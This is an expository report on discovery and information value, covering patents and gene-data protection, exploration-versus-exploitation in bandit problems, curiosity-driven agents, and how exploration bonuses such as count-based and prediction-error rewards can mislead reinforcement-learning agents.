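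Suppose hail has destroyed much of a fruit crop, and one trader hears about it a day before everyone else. She buys 1,000 crates at 10 each and sells them the next day at 15, for a profit of 5,000. The people who sold to her miss out on the same 5,000. Her early knowledge doesn't save any fruit, and the news would have come out the next day anyway. She would pay up to 5,000 to hear the news a day early, although hearing it early has no value to society. If ten traders each spend 500 trying to hear it first, together they waste 5,000.

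Hirshleifer also asked what a community of similar people should pay an outsider to tell them all at the same time which future to expect. "The answer is: NONE," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Still Titled's blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009). In his example, people can trade but can't change what they produce. The information has no value to them as a group because, like the trial of treatment C, it doesn't improve any decision. The blog post objects that this conflicts with common sense, and Hirshleifer's answer would be wrong if people could use a warning to pick the fruit before the hail came.

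Inventors can also profit from knowing first. Someone who invents a cheaper way to process cotton can buy cotton-growing land before announcing the invention, then sell the land when its price rises. The invention is useful, but the profit on the land comes from the previous owners. That profit and the invention's own earnings can together exceed the benefit to society. An inventor without a patent therefore does not necessarily earn too little.

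Exclusive rights can also overpay discoverers when rivals are close behind. Suppose a discovery brings society a benefit of 100 a year, and a rival would have made it one year later. The first finder has contributed one year of benefit, or 100. But the right to half the benefit for 20 years is worth 1,000, if later years count as much as earlier ones. Science has a similar problem when all the credit goes to whoever is first.

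*Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) analyses a race between two firms for a single invention. Each firm has the same chance of success, but because they try different approaches, the invention is more likely if both try. Suppose the invention is worth 100, one firm alone has a 50% chance and two firms together have an 80% chance. The second firm adds 0.3 × 100 = 30 to the expected benefit. But if the winner gets a patent worth the full 100, and each firm is equally likely to win, the second firm expects to earn 0.4 × 100 = 40. If its research costs 35, it will join the race even though this leaves society worse off by 5.

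In this one-off race, patents lead to at least as much research as would be best for society, and without patents there is at most that much. Bessen and Maskin still prefer patents here, provided that very valuable inventions are common enough that missing them would be worse for society than doing too much research.

Hirshleifer's argument and the shared-knowledge model are compatible because they describe different sources of income. A finder is underpaid to the extent that others benefit from the find without paying for it, and overpaid to the extent that its income comes at other people's expense or from a discovery that was about to happen anyway. A laboratory that beats its rival by a week and publishes a result that thousands of people use may be underpaid in the first respect and overpaid in the second. Someone setting a discovery reward would need to estimate both how valuable the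 knowledge is and how much sooner the reward will bring it.

### When each discovery builds on the last

Patents look worse when one invention makes the next one possible. Bessen and Maskin call such innovation sequential and give the example of spreadsheets, where Lotus 1-2-3 built on VisiCalc and Microsoft's Excel built on Lotus. They also assume that innovation is complementary, meaning that firms try different approaches and are together more likely to succeed than any one firm alone. An imitator may then use what it has learned to make the next invention.

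Even the original inventor can gain from imitation. Suppose each invention earns 100 and makes another possible, until an attempt fails and the line of research ends. With one firm and a 50% chance of success on each attempt, the line produces two inventions on average, counting the original, and the inventor earns 200 before research costs. If an imitator joins and raises the chance to 80%, the average rises to five inventions. The inventor gets only half the income from each, but that still comes to 250. After research costs, the inventor is better off with the imitator as long as each attempt costs each firm less than about 17.

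In Bessen and Maskin's sequential model, inventors still generally do too little research without patents, but the shortfall is smaller than in the one-off race. Patents lower innovation and social welfare on average, under the same assumptions that favoured them in the one-off race. Under somewhat stricter assumptions, inventors themselves do better without patents.

This case for going without protection holds only if imitation is slow or costly. If rivals could copy every invention immediately and for free, the inventor would earn nothing, and Bessen and Maskin agree that some protection would then be essential. They argue that software and electronics firms usually have some advantage over imitators, because rivals need specialised knowledge and time to catch up.

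Supporters of patents reply that a patent holder can sell licences to anyone with a promising follow-on idea. Both sides could gain from a licence, but they have to agree on a fee, and the patent holder may not know how much the other firm expects to earn. If the patent holder asks too much, the other firm doesn't do the follow-on research. Bessen and Maskin compare this with oil fields, where several owners can often earn more by managing production together, but in one case they cite, such agreements fully covered only 12 of 3,000 fields.

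Ideas are also hard to sell because buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, known as Arrow's disclosure paradox, in 1962. It is usually an argument for protection, since an inventor with a patent can show an invention to buyers without giving it away. But protection for an early discovery can create the same problem for the next inventor, who may have to explain an unprotected idea to the rights holder to get a licence. The rights holder could then develop the idea itself.

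Bessen and Maskin draw their evidence from the American software industry, where court decisions in the 1980s and 1990s greatly strengthened patent protection for computer programs. Bessen and Hunt found in 2004 that the firms that acquired most of these patents reduced their research spending relative to sales. This finding doesn't fit the idea that stronger patents lead to more research, but the industry also changed in many other ways then, and research spending can fall relative to sales just because sales grow. Genetics allows better comparisons, because researchers can follow thousands of similar discoveries with and without protection.

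### Protection on human genes

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and, from 1996, required laboratories to post new gene sequences online within 24 hours. In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to sequence the genome faster. It published a draft in 2001 and stopped sequencing, while the public project continued and had sequenced all of Celera's genes by 2003. Celera controlled the use of each gene's data by contract until the public project had sequenced that gene too. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, but firms needed a licence for any commercial product. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the data would soon be free.

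Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this episode to measure how protection affects later work. She compared 1,682 genes that Celera had held with 2,851 other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Diagnostic tests used 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

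Part of this gap has nothing to do with protection. The public project had deliberately targeted genes of known medical importance, which left Celera with less promising ones. Williams dealt with this in three ways:

- She adjusted for how much scientists had already published about each gene and for its position in the genome. The gap became smaller but did not disappear.
- She followed the same genes over time. While Celera's protection lasted, a gene had about 0.11 fewer papers a year than after it ended, against an average of 0.24 for all genes.
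- She compared 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes had to wait. The annual number of papers soon evened out, but scientists still knew less in later years about the genes that had waited.

Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's protection reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. The comparison between 2002 and 2003 suggests that one more year of protection may have prevented a year of research that scientists never made up. Williams also cites Murray and colleagues' study of genetically engineered mice on which DuPont held rights. When those rights ended, citations to papers on these mice rose by 20% to 40% relative to papers on other mice.

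Licensing does not seem to have solved the problem. Firms usually negotiated with Celera after doing their research, when they had already spent the money and were in a weak bargaining position. They also had to reveal their ideas to a company that was developing gene-based products of its own. Even academics were unsure of the rules. One told Williams she didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

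Gene patents seem to have had a different effect. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, linked the gene sequences claimed in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later scientific research and commercial investment. Patented genes attracted more follow-on work than other genes, but they had looked more valuable before anyone patented them, so this time a simple comparison is biased in favor of patents. The American Economic Association explains that researchers naturally try to patent genes that seem likely to lead to valuable discoveries.

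To remove this bias, Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so similar applications can have different outcomes partly by chance. With both methods, they found that gene patents had on average no quantitatively important effect on follow-on innovation.

The difference most likely arose because Celera restricted access to the data themselves. Researchers had to accept its terms before they could see a sequence, and they couldn't pass it on. A patent holder has to publish what it claims, so other scientists can read the sequence and explore possible uses, even if they later need permission to sell a product. This explanation fits surveys of biomedical researchers by Walsh, Cho and Cohen, cited by Williams, in which limited access to data, software and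 other research inputs seems to influence which projects scientists choose. But the two studies don't test the explanation directly, and an average effect near zero could hide harm to research on some genes and benefits to research on others.

It is also unclear how much research Celera's protection prevented. If scientists avoided Celera's genes and studied others instead, total research may have fallen by less than 20% to 30%, or not at all. The loss would then depend on how much less useful their second-choice projects were.

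Both studies measure what happened after a discovery, so they don't show whether the prospect of protection encouraged anyone to make it. Celera may have entered the race partly because it expected to own what it found. After Celera entered, the public project moved its target for finishing the genome from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credit Celera with the change. If they are right, protection may have delayed work on Celera's genes for two years while speeding up work on the genome as a whole.

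## Why learning the most and earning the most need different behaviour

The conflicts described so far come from pay and rivals, but finding knowledge and using it also compete without them. Suppose a doctor only wants to cure as many patients as possible. She learns little about other treatments if she always gives the one that has worked best so far, but if she tests them all thoroughly, many patients get a worse treatment.

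### Two ways to score a search

The standard model of this choice is the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. An agent faces several options, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward with its own average, which the agent doesn't know. In every round the agent picks one arm and sees only its reward.

Suppose three treatments cure 60, 50 and 30 of every 100 patients, and a trial has 300 patients. One way to score the trial is by its cumulative regret, the total reward lost during the trial compared with always choosing the best option:

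R(n) = Σ [μ* − μ(I_t)], summed over rounds t = 1 to n

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(I_t) that of the option chosen in round t. The other way is by its simple regret, the reward lost by the single option J_n that the agent recommends after the trial:

r(n) = μ* − μ(J_n)

If the doctors give each treatment to 100 patients, the cumulative regret is (100 × 0.1) + (100 × 0.3) = 40 cures. If they instead shift patients toward whatever seems to work, and the groups end up with 240, 40 and 20 patients, the cumulative regret is 4 + 6 = 10 cures, but the doctors know less about the treatments they rarely used. On a rough calculation that treats the group sizes as fixed, they have a 12% chance of recommending the 50% treatment by mistake, compared with 8% under the equal split. That means about five fewer cures per 1,000 later patients. The equal split therefore produces more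 cures overall if more than about 6,000 people later get the recommended treatment.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2011), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the two scores with a medical trial and a cosmetics test. Patients in a trial for a severe disease need a cure, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics firm can compare formulas for a cream by measuring skin moisture in a separate test phase. It cares how good the cream it finally sells is, and testing a poor formula is no more expensive than testing a good one. Bubeck and colleagues came to the idea through programs that play the board game Go, which simulate many possible moves before playing one. Simulating a bad move takes no more computing time than simulating a good one.

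Cumulative regret and simple regret both measure the benefit from use, but at different times. A team paid for every patient cured during a trial has a reason to keep cumulative regret low, while a team paid according to how well the recommended treatment does afterwards has a reason to keep simple regret low. Ederer and Manso's most successful lemonade contract, which counted only later profits, was close to the second arrangement.

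### A limit on doing both

An agent that earns a lot during the trial must have learned something. If it recommends an option at random, with probability proportional to how often it tried that option, its expected simple regret equals its expected cumulative regret divided by n. For the unequal trial above, that would be 10/300, or about 3 lost cures per 100 patients.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that low cumulative regret also sets a limit on how good the recommendation can be. Their theorem covers any rule for choosing and recommending options. It assumes that for every set of options with rewards of 0 or 1, the rule's expected cumulative regret is at most C·ε(n). The constant C may depend on the options, but the function ε(n) may not. Now take any three or more such options, with success rates that all differ and are all below 100%. For at least one ordering of these options,

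expected r(n) ≥ (Δ/2) × exp(−D·ε(n))

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best, and D is a constant that doesn't depend on n. The more slowly cumulative regret grows, the higher this minimum is. The theorem has to mention the ordering because some rules are lucky. An agent that always picks whatever comes first on the list has no regret when the best option happens to be there.

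The proof considers a trial in which the best treatment happens to fail on everyone who gets it. The doctors then have the same evidence as if it never worked. A rule with low cumulative regret must also do well when a treatment really is useless, so it must soon stop giving patients a treatment that keeps failing. But the fewer patients who get the best treatment, the more likely it is to fail on all of them by chance. With a cure rate of 60%, the chance of this is about 1% for five patients and 1 in 10,000 for ten.

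Suppose the worst treatment has also failed on everyone. The doctors can't tell the best from the worst, so they would make the same recommendation if someone swapped the two. In at least one of the two cases, they miss the best treatment at least half the time. Low cumulative regret keeps the number of patients on both treatments within a multiple of ε(n), which gives the exponential in the formula.

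The slowest possible growth of cumulative regret is logarithmic, in proportion to ln n. Agents can achieve it with a rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), which chooses the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(α ln t / T)

where T is the number of times the agent has tried the option and α sets how much it explores. The second term gives rarely tried options the benefit of the doubt. With ε(n) = ln n, the minimum in the theorem becomes (Δ/2) × n^(−D), so the simple regret can fall only polynomially, like 1/n or 1/n². If the agent tries all K options equally often and recommends the one with the best average, the expected simple regret is at most the sum of Δ_i × exp(−Δ_i² × n/K) over the inferior options, where Δ_i is how far option i falls short of the best. This falls exponentially.

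Suppose each method currently has an expected simple regret of 0.01. If the regret falls like 1/n², doubling the length of the trial reduces it to 0.0025, and doubling again reduces it to about 0.0006. If it falls exponentially, each doubling roughly squares it, to 0.0001 and then to 0.00000001. For UCB with α = 2, Bubeck and colleagues prove a bound that falls like 1/n² in long trials, provided the agent recommends the option it tried most. Raising α to 3 improves the bound to 1/n⁴ but allows more cumulative regret.

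### Why equal testing can still lose

The theorem is about long trials. In shorter ones, UCB often gives a better recommendation than an equal split. With 20 treatments and 200 patients, an equal split gives each treatment ten patients, even those that are clearly hopeless. UCB soon assigns more patients to the leading treatments, where the doctors most need data.

Bubeck and colleagues simulated two problems with 20 options, running each 10,000 times. Equal testing did well for about the first 80 rounds in one problem, but UCB did better in both in runs of moderate length. Equal testing never overtook UCB in the simulations, although their theorem implies that it eventually would. By then the simple regret is usually tiny, sometimes too small for the computer to represent, so the theorem is a poor reason to split a trial equally. It is still a reason not to judge a search only by what it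 earns along the way. Other rules can drop clearly poor options early while still comparing the best ones closely.

The conflict is also about speed, since an agent can eventually do well on both scores. Bubeck and colleagues show how to turn any search method whose recommendations approach the best option into one that also earns well. The agent alternates single rounds of exploration with longer and longer stretches of using its latest recommendation, first for one round, then for two, then for three, and so on. After 5,150 rounds, it has explored in only 100. Its average loss per round shrinks toward zero, though more slowly than with UCB.

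### Designs between the two extremes

A planner can choose how much regret to accept in return for better knowledge. In *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023) study this choice for experiments that should both treat participants well and measure the differences between options accurately. Accurate measurement is a broader aim than a good recommendation, since a regulator may want to know how much worse a rejected drug is. Simchi-Levi and Wang call a design Pareto optimal if improving it on one aim would make it worse on the other. They derive a condition that exactly identifies these designs, and present one such design that planners can adjust toward either aim.

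Xie, Cao and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, extend this work to choosing several actions at once. A video platform, for instance, might introduce several changes together and measure total viewing time. In their method, the algorithm chooses a combination completely at random with probability 1/(2t^b) in round t, and the planner sets b between 0 and ½. Over 10,000 rounds, b = 0 produces about 5,000 random choices and b = ½ only about 100. The guaranteed limit on the error in the measured differences is ten times as large with b = ½ as with b = 0.

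The platform can improve this trade-off by recording how each change performed, rather than only the total. The measurements then become more accurate, while the regret of the proposed methods stays of the same order. These mathematical guarantees ignore constant factors, so a planner can't use them to find the best b for a particular experiment. But they suggest that a funder who wants more knowledge from a trial should consider whether it could record more detail before asking more participants to accept inferior options.

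### Exploring one option while using another

In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent can learn about an option only by using it. But an investor can study a company without buying its shares, and a government can evaluate a policy it hasn't adopted. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) models an agent who can learn about one project while using another.

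There are two projects, each either good or worthless. At every moment the agent decides which one to use and how to divide its attention between them. Attention to a project eventually brings conclusive news about whether it is good. The agent doesn't see the payoff from the project it uses, so it learns only through attention. Lizzeri and colleagues require the agent to spend at least a share s of its attention on the project it uses. With s = 1, the agent learns only about that project, as in an ordinary bandit. With s = 0, it can explore freely. Values of s between 0 and 1 cover the intermediate cases.

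Suppose one project certainly pays L and the other pays H, which is larger, if it is good. If r is the rate at which the agent discounts future income and λ is the faster of the rates at which good and bad news arrive, the agent should use the risky project when the probability that it is good exceeds

(r + λ(1 − s))L / ((r + λ)H − λsL)

For example, suppose the safe project pays 10 a year and the risky one pays 15 if it is good. The agent discounts by 10% a year, and with full attention, news arrives after two years on average (λ = 0.5).

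| Share of attention tied to the project in use | Probability above which the agent uses the risky project |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 0% | 67% |

In the ordinary bandit, an agent with a probability just above 25% gives up a certain 10 a year for an expected 3.75 from the risky project, because it has no other way to learn. An agent that can explore separately keeps the safe income until the risky project is worth more on average. Exploring separately helps agents with middling patience most, because very patient agents lose little by learning through use and very impatient ones hardly benefit from information.

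Separate exploration also prevents an agent from settling on an inferior option and never discovering the mistake, as can happen in an ordinary bandit. Lizzeri and colleagues prove that whenever s is even slightly below 1, the agent ends up using the better project in the long run. This result requires a long-lived agent. A series of short-lived managers might each prefer to study whatever helps during their own term, and none would begin a search that takes longer.

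When both projects are uncertain, the agent may do best to use the one with the higher average payoff and study the other. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of paying 10 and project B has a 20% chance of paying 15. A is worth 8 on average and B is worth 3, so the agent uses A. Suppose also that conclusive news takes equally long to get about either project, and is as likely to arrive if the project is good as if it is bad. Learning about B has a 20% chance of raising the agent's income from 8 to 15, an expected gain of 1.4. Learning about A has a 20% chance of showing that A is worthless, so that the agent switches to B and gains 3, an expected gain of 0.6. The agent should therefore use A and study B. If B could pay at most 7, even good news about it wouldn't change the agent's choice, so studying B first would be as useless as the earlier trial of treatment C.

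In the model, exploration has its own supply of attention. Many organisations can only explore by taking time away from using what they already know, so they would gain less from separating exploration and use than the model predicts.

### Should curiosity be a separate goal?

Lizzeri and colleagues separate the activities but keep a single goal, since their agent explores only to earn more later. Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, propose separating the goals too, so that an animal or program has two independent aims, to collect reward and to learn for its own sake. They argue that the dilemma arises because people assume that exploration must serve reward.

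They measure the value of an observation by how much it changes the agent's memory. In the simplest version of their rule, the agent compares its most recent reward R with the most recent information value E:

- if R ≥ E − η, seek reward
- otherwise, explore whatever promises the most learning

The threshold η represents boredom and stops the agent from pursuing ever smaller amounts of information. The authors prove that choosing the more valuable aim at each step, information or reward, is optimal, but this strategy maximises the sum over time of whichever value is larger rather than total reward. They openly concede that "we might have cheated" by replacing one problem with another.

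They tested the rule in simulations. In bandit tasks, it collected about as much reward as seven other strategies, or slightly more. It did much better in a deceptive task, where the best of ten options got worse during the first 20 trials before recovering. In that task, agents that explored to earn more did little better than chance. The rule also coped better when the experimenters set the agents' parameters at random.

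This shows that an agent can collect a lot of reward without exploring to get it. But in the reward-collecting bandit tasks, the only thing to learn was how much reward each option gave, so curiosity usually led the agents to useful facts. The result therefore doesn't show that useful exploration needs no connection with reward. The rival strategies were also simple rules, so their failure in the deceptive task is little evidence of how an agent that works out the value of information would perform.

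A more basic difficulty with comparing R and E is that the result depends on the units used to measure reward. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.6, its last observation had an information value of 0.3, and η is zero. The agent seeks reward. If we record every reward in units ten times as large, the same reward becomes 0.06 and the agent explores instead, even though the problem hasn't changed. To compare the two, we have to decide how much reward a unit of learning is worth. Peterson and Verstynen do this by assuming that reward and learning are equally important for survival. They also have no way yet to derive the right level of boredom for a given problem. Their paper is a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

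The theory has more support as a description of people. Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) cite studies in which humans and other animals reliably preferred to receive information they couldn't use, which theories based only on reward don't explain. In an experiment by Gershman and Niv, described in *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, people could choose a familiar option that paid off 50% of the time or a new one that paid off 20% of the time. Their earlier experience gave them reason to choose the familiar option, yet they chose the new one in more than 40% of trials.

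Such curiosity can reduce what people earn. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that people searching for money explored too much, going to new parts of the environment even when this didn't help. In their model, people's optimism about finding a larger reward determines how they weigh novelty against money. If the model is right, learning and earning are less independent aims in people than Peterson and Verstynen propose.

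The opposing view, known as the value-of-information argument, is that exploration is valuable only if it improves decisions. It correctly implies that C is not worth trying. Calculating this value is difficult in practice because an agent would have to consider every sequence of results it might see and what it would do after each one. Agents that look only one step ahead can miss facts that become useful in combination.

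An agent guided by its goal also has no reason to question the goal. Suppose a clinic rewards a program for lowering patients' blood pressure, as a proxy for longer life. The program may explore many ways to lower blood pressure, but it earns no reward for checking whether the patients live longer. Curiosity independent of the goal might reveal that the proxy is bad, but only by luck. A clinic that doubts its proxy would do better to pay someone to test it.

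### Paying only for information about the best option

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proposed a middle course in 2014, called information-directed sampling. The agent values information separately from immediate reward, as a curious agent does. But it counts only information about which option is best. In each round it chooses the option, or the random mixture of options, with the lowest value of

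(expected regret in this round)² / (expected information about which option is best)

The agent accepts a large immediate loss only if it expects to learn a lot about which option is best. Russo and Van Roy proved that the expected cumulative regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, and that this bound is lower when the agent starts with a good idea of the best option.

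The three treatments from the beginning of the report show how earning the most differs from following curiosity. A cures 60% of patients, B is equally likely to cure 80% or 30%, and C is equally likely to cure 50% or 20%. B is the best treatment if it cures 80%, and otherwise A is, so a doctor who knew which was best would cure 70% of patients on average. The table gives the expected result of treating one patient, with information measured in bits (one bit is the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers).

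| Treatment | Expected regret | Information about its own cure rate | Information about which treatment is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0 |

Information-directed sampling gives B to the next patient and never chooses C. A doctor who followed Peterson and Verstynen's rule and measured information this way would also find B more interesting at first. But once she knew B's cure rate, C would be the only treatment left to learn about. She would then explore C whenever her latest reward was low enough, unless her boredom threshold was above 0.07.

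Information-directed sampling doesn't remove the other problems. The doctor still needs sensible initial probabilities and the right goal, and, like the clinic's program, she would not notice a bad proxy. The method is designed to keep cumulative regret low, so Bubeck and colleagues' limit applies to it too. It also doesn't account for how many patients are still to come, so it would choose B even if only one were left. That patient should get A, which has a 60% chance of working against 55% for B, because nobody will use what the doctor learns.

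## How exploration bonuses lead learning agents astray

Information-directed sampling suits an agent that can list its options and put a probability on each possible result. A program learning a video game from the images on the screen can't do that, so its designers often give it a discovery reward for novelty instead.

### Why designers add a bonus

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. John Aslanides stresses in his thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), that this differs from ordinary machine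 learning because the agent learns only from what its own actions lead to.

This works badly when rewards are sparse. Suppose a maze has one exit, only the exit pays, and reaching it takes a particular sequence of 20 moves with four choices each time. An agent that moves at random will get there about once in a trillion attempts. Until then every policy earns zero, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add an exploration bonus, also called an intrinsic reward:

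total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The weight β sets how much the bonus counts. Three kinds of bonus are common:

- Count-based: bonus = 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in situation s. The fourth visit pays half as much as the first.
- Prediction error: bonus = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖². The agent trains a model to predict what it will see next, and earns more when the model is wrong.
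- Random network distillation: bonus = ‖ĝ(s) − g(s)‖². Here g is a neural network with random weights that never change, and ĝ is a second network that learns to copy g's output in the situations the agent visits. The copy is good for familiar situations and poor for new ones.

Counting must be adjusted for video games, where the same screen rarely appears twice, so Bellemare and colleagues proposed a pseudo-count in 2016. A model assigns the current screen a probability p, which rises to p′ after the model is trained on that screen once more. The pseudo-count is p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p). If the probability rises from 10% to 10.9%, the agent treats the screen as if it had seen it about ten times, and if it rises to 18%, about once.

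None of these bonus formulas includes the task. Designers hope that an agent seeking unfamiliar situations will come across the task reward along the way.

### Noise, danger and the size of the bonus

Suppose the maze also contains a television that turns black (0) or white (1) at random at every step. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 however long the agent watches. The corridors become predictable after a few visits and stop earning the agent a bonus. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1, watching the television forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25, while an exit with a reward of 10 that lies 50 moves away is worth about 6. An agent that maximises its total reward will stay in front of the television, and a more capable learner will do so more reliably. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

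In 2018, Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues gave agents trained with an exploration bonus a television whose channel they could change. The television drastically slowed learning, according to Metoyer's *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), although some agents still eventually collected the task reward.

The other two bonuses work better when the television has only ten pictures. They shrink as the counts rise and the copying network learns all ten. But the count-based bonus shrinks so slowly that 1,000 looks at a single picture still give a total reward of about 62, and that total grows without limit as the looks continue. If the screen shows static that never repeats, an exact count records every picture as new.

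Lowering β is the obvious remedy. At β = 0.1 the black-and-white television is worth only 2.5, so the agent leaves for the exit, though it would still stay if the exit were more than about 140 moves away. A lower β also gives the agent less reason to look for an exit it has never found. The designer has to choose β before anyone knows how far away the reward is. As with Peterson and Verstynen's rule for curiosity, this choice sets how much reward a unit of novelty is worth.

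Exploration bonuses can attract agents to danger even in environments without noise. Burda, Edwards, Storkey and Klimov introduced random network distillation in 2018 and tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of traps. After collecting all the rewards they could reliably get, the agents kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. This is probably because dangerous positions are hard to reach and survive, so they remain rare in the agent's experience. With a count-based bonus, an agent would earn 0.01 for entering a corridor it has visited 10,000 times, but 0.2 for reaching a spot beside the skull it has visited 25 times.

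### Success on one Atari game

*Montezuma's Revenge* was the standard test for exploration because it gives no points until the player has made a long series of correct moves. Programs without an exploration bonus typically scored close to zero. Adding a bonus called random network distillation raised the average score above that of an average human player, which looked like a breakthrough in exploration generally.

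Taiga, Fedus, Machado and colleagues (2019) compared several exploration bonuses using the same learning algorithm on many Atari games. The bonuses raised scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*. On the other games that are hard to explore, they did not meaningfully outperform an agent that occasionally picks a random action. On easy games, the methods that did best on *Montezuma's Revenge* often did worse than that simple agent. Researchers had been using *Montezuma's Revenge* to judge exploration in general, and had found methods that suited that game.

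In 2020, Badia and colleagues' Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. It used novelty bonuses, but trained a family of policies with different values of β and learned which to use as training went on. Its success supports the view that a fixed β was part of the problem, though Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames of play.

The benefit of a bonus varies widely between tasks. In Metoyer's experiments, a small bonus for new views raised the average success rate during training from 29% to 60% on a task with a key and a locked door. On another task, in which the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a box, the rate rose from 0.3% to 0.6%.

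### Why surprise attracts an agent to noise

A bonus for learning should stop when there is nothing left to learn. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau took this idea to its limit with an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. The agent needs no teacher to reward it.

The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works. If hypothesis ν has probability w_ν, the agent's forecast for an observation e is the weighted average

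ξ(e) = Σ w_ν ν(e)

Orseau's early knowledge-seeking agents received more reward for observations they had considered improbable. The Shannon agent's reward is −log ξ(e) and the Square agent's is −ξ(e), where ξ(e) is the probability the agent assigned to observation e. Rewarding surprise makes sense in a deterministic world, because an agent can be surprised there only if it doesn't yet know which hypothesis is true. But in a random world, an observation can also be improbable by chance, and the formulas give the same reward in both cases.

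Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, pay the agent for information gain, which is the fall in its uncertainty about the hypotheses:

information gain = Ent(w before e) − Ent(w after e)

Ent is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose a sealed box holds a red or a blue ball with equal probability, and a fair coin lies beside it.

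| | Average surprise | Average information gain |
|---|---|---|
| First look into the box | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Second look into the box | 0 | 0 |
| Each toss of the coin | 1 bit | 0 |

Every hypothesis gives heads a 50% chance, so the result of a toss can't favour one over another. If the agent didn't know whether the coin was fair, the first tosses would earn a reward, but it would shrink towards zero as the agent found out. Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the results of actions it never takes. The agent plans for future information, and a trap leaves little more to learn, so it also avoids inescapable traps, unlike the agents that jumped over the skull.

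*AIXIjs* compares the three agents on a grid of 100 cells. In one test, a cell next to the start produces random signals. The Shannon and Square agents stop exploring and watch it, while the agent that seeks information explores normally. The thesis also measures how much of an ordinary grid the agents visit within 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs. The only randomness in that grid comes from a dispenser that gives a reward 75% of the time.

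| Agent | Does not know the layout | Knows everything except where the dispenser is |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 99% | 77% |
| Square | 87% | 66% |
| Shannon | 73% | 66% |

Shannon's bonus has no upper limit, and Aslanides suspects this is why Shannon does worse than Square on the unknown layout. The rarer an event, the larger the bonus, so the agent's planning is misdirected toward events that almost never happen.

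Information gain is the better bonus in these tests, but it takes a lot of computation. The agent must work out how each possible observation would change its belief in every hypothesis, and in the thesis the computing time can grow with the square of the number of hypotheses. The theoretical version covers every world that a computer could simulate, so nobody can run it exactly. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that a program could get as close as desired to the ideal agent if it ran long enough, but nobody could tell when it had run long enough. Prediction errors and counts are popular largely because they take much less computation.

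### The alarm environment

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines what each bonus encourages when the agent maximises it perfectly. This rules out poor learning as the reason an agent fails.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm, which rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent chooses one of two permanent modes:

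- Inspection tells the agent straight away whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then stays off.
- Play keeps the display on. It shows a digit and a colour in response to the agent's button presses. The agent controls the digit, and the colour is a fair coin toss.

The agent hears the alarm in either mode. Steps that show the display alternate with steps on which the alarm may ring. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, which is the same whether or not the alarm will ring, so it learns nothing by watching. For the bonuses that depend on beliefs, the chance that the alarm never rings is one half. If it does ring, each further step of delay is half as likely as the one before.

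Inspection is the better way to explore because an agent that inspected could toss a coin to generate a sequence of digits and colours just like those it would have seen in play mode. An agent that played can't reliably work out what it would have learned by inspecting. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still be about to ring or may never ring, so in the worst case the agent can only guess.

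The choice of mode depends on what the agent earns:

| Objective | What it pays for | Mode chosen | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based bonus | Observations seen rarely so far | Play | Total over any fixed period of at least 64 steps |
| Shannon and Square | Surprise | Play | Any discount factor between 0 and 1 |
| Empowerment | Influence of the agent's actions on what it sees later | Play | Any such discount factor, or the long-run average |
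| Information gain and Brier gain | Reduced uncertainty; squared changes in belief | Inspection | Any fixed period, or any such discount factor |
| Hellinger and absolute change | Two other measures of how far beliefs move | Inspection | Any such discount factor, or the undiscounted total |

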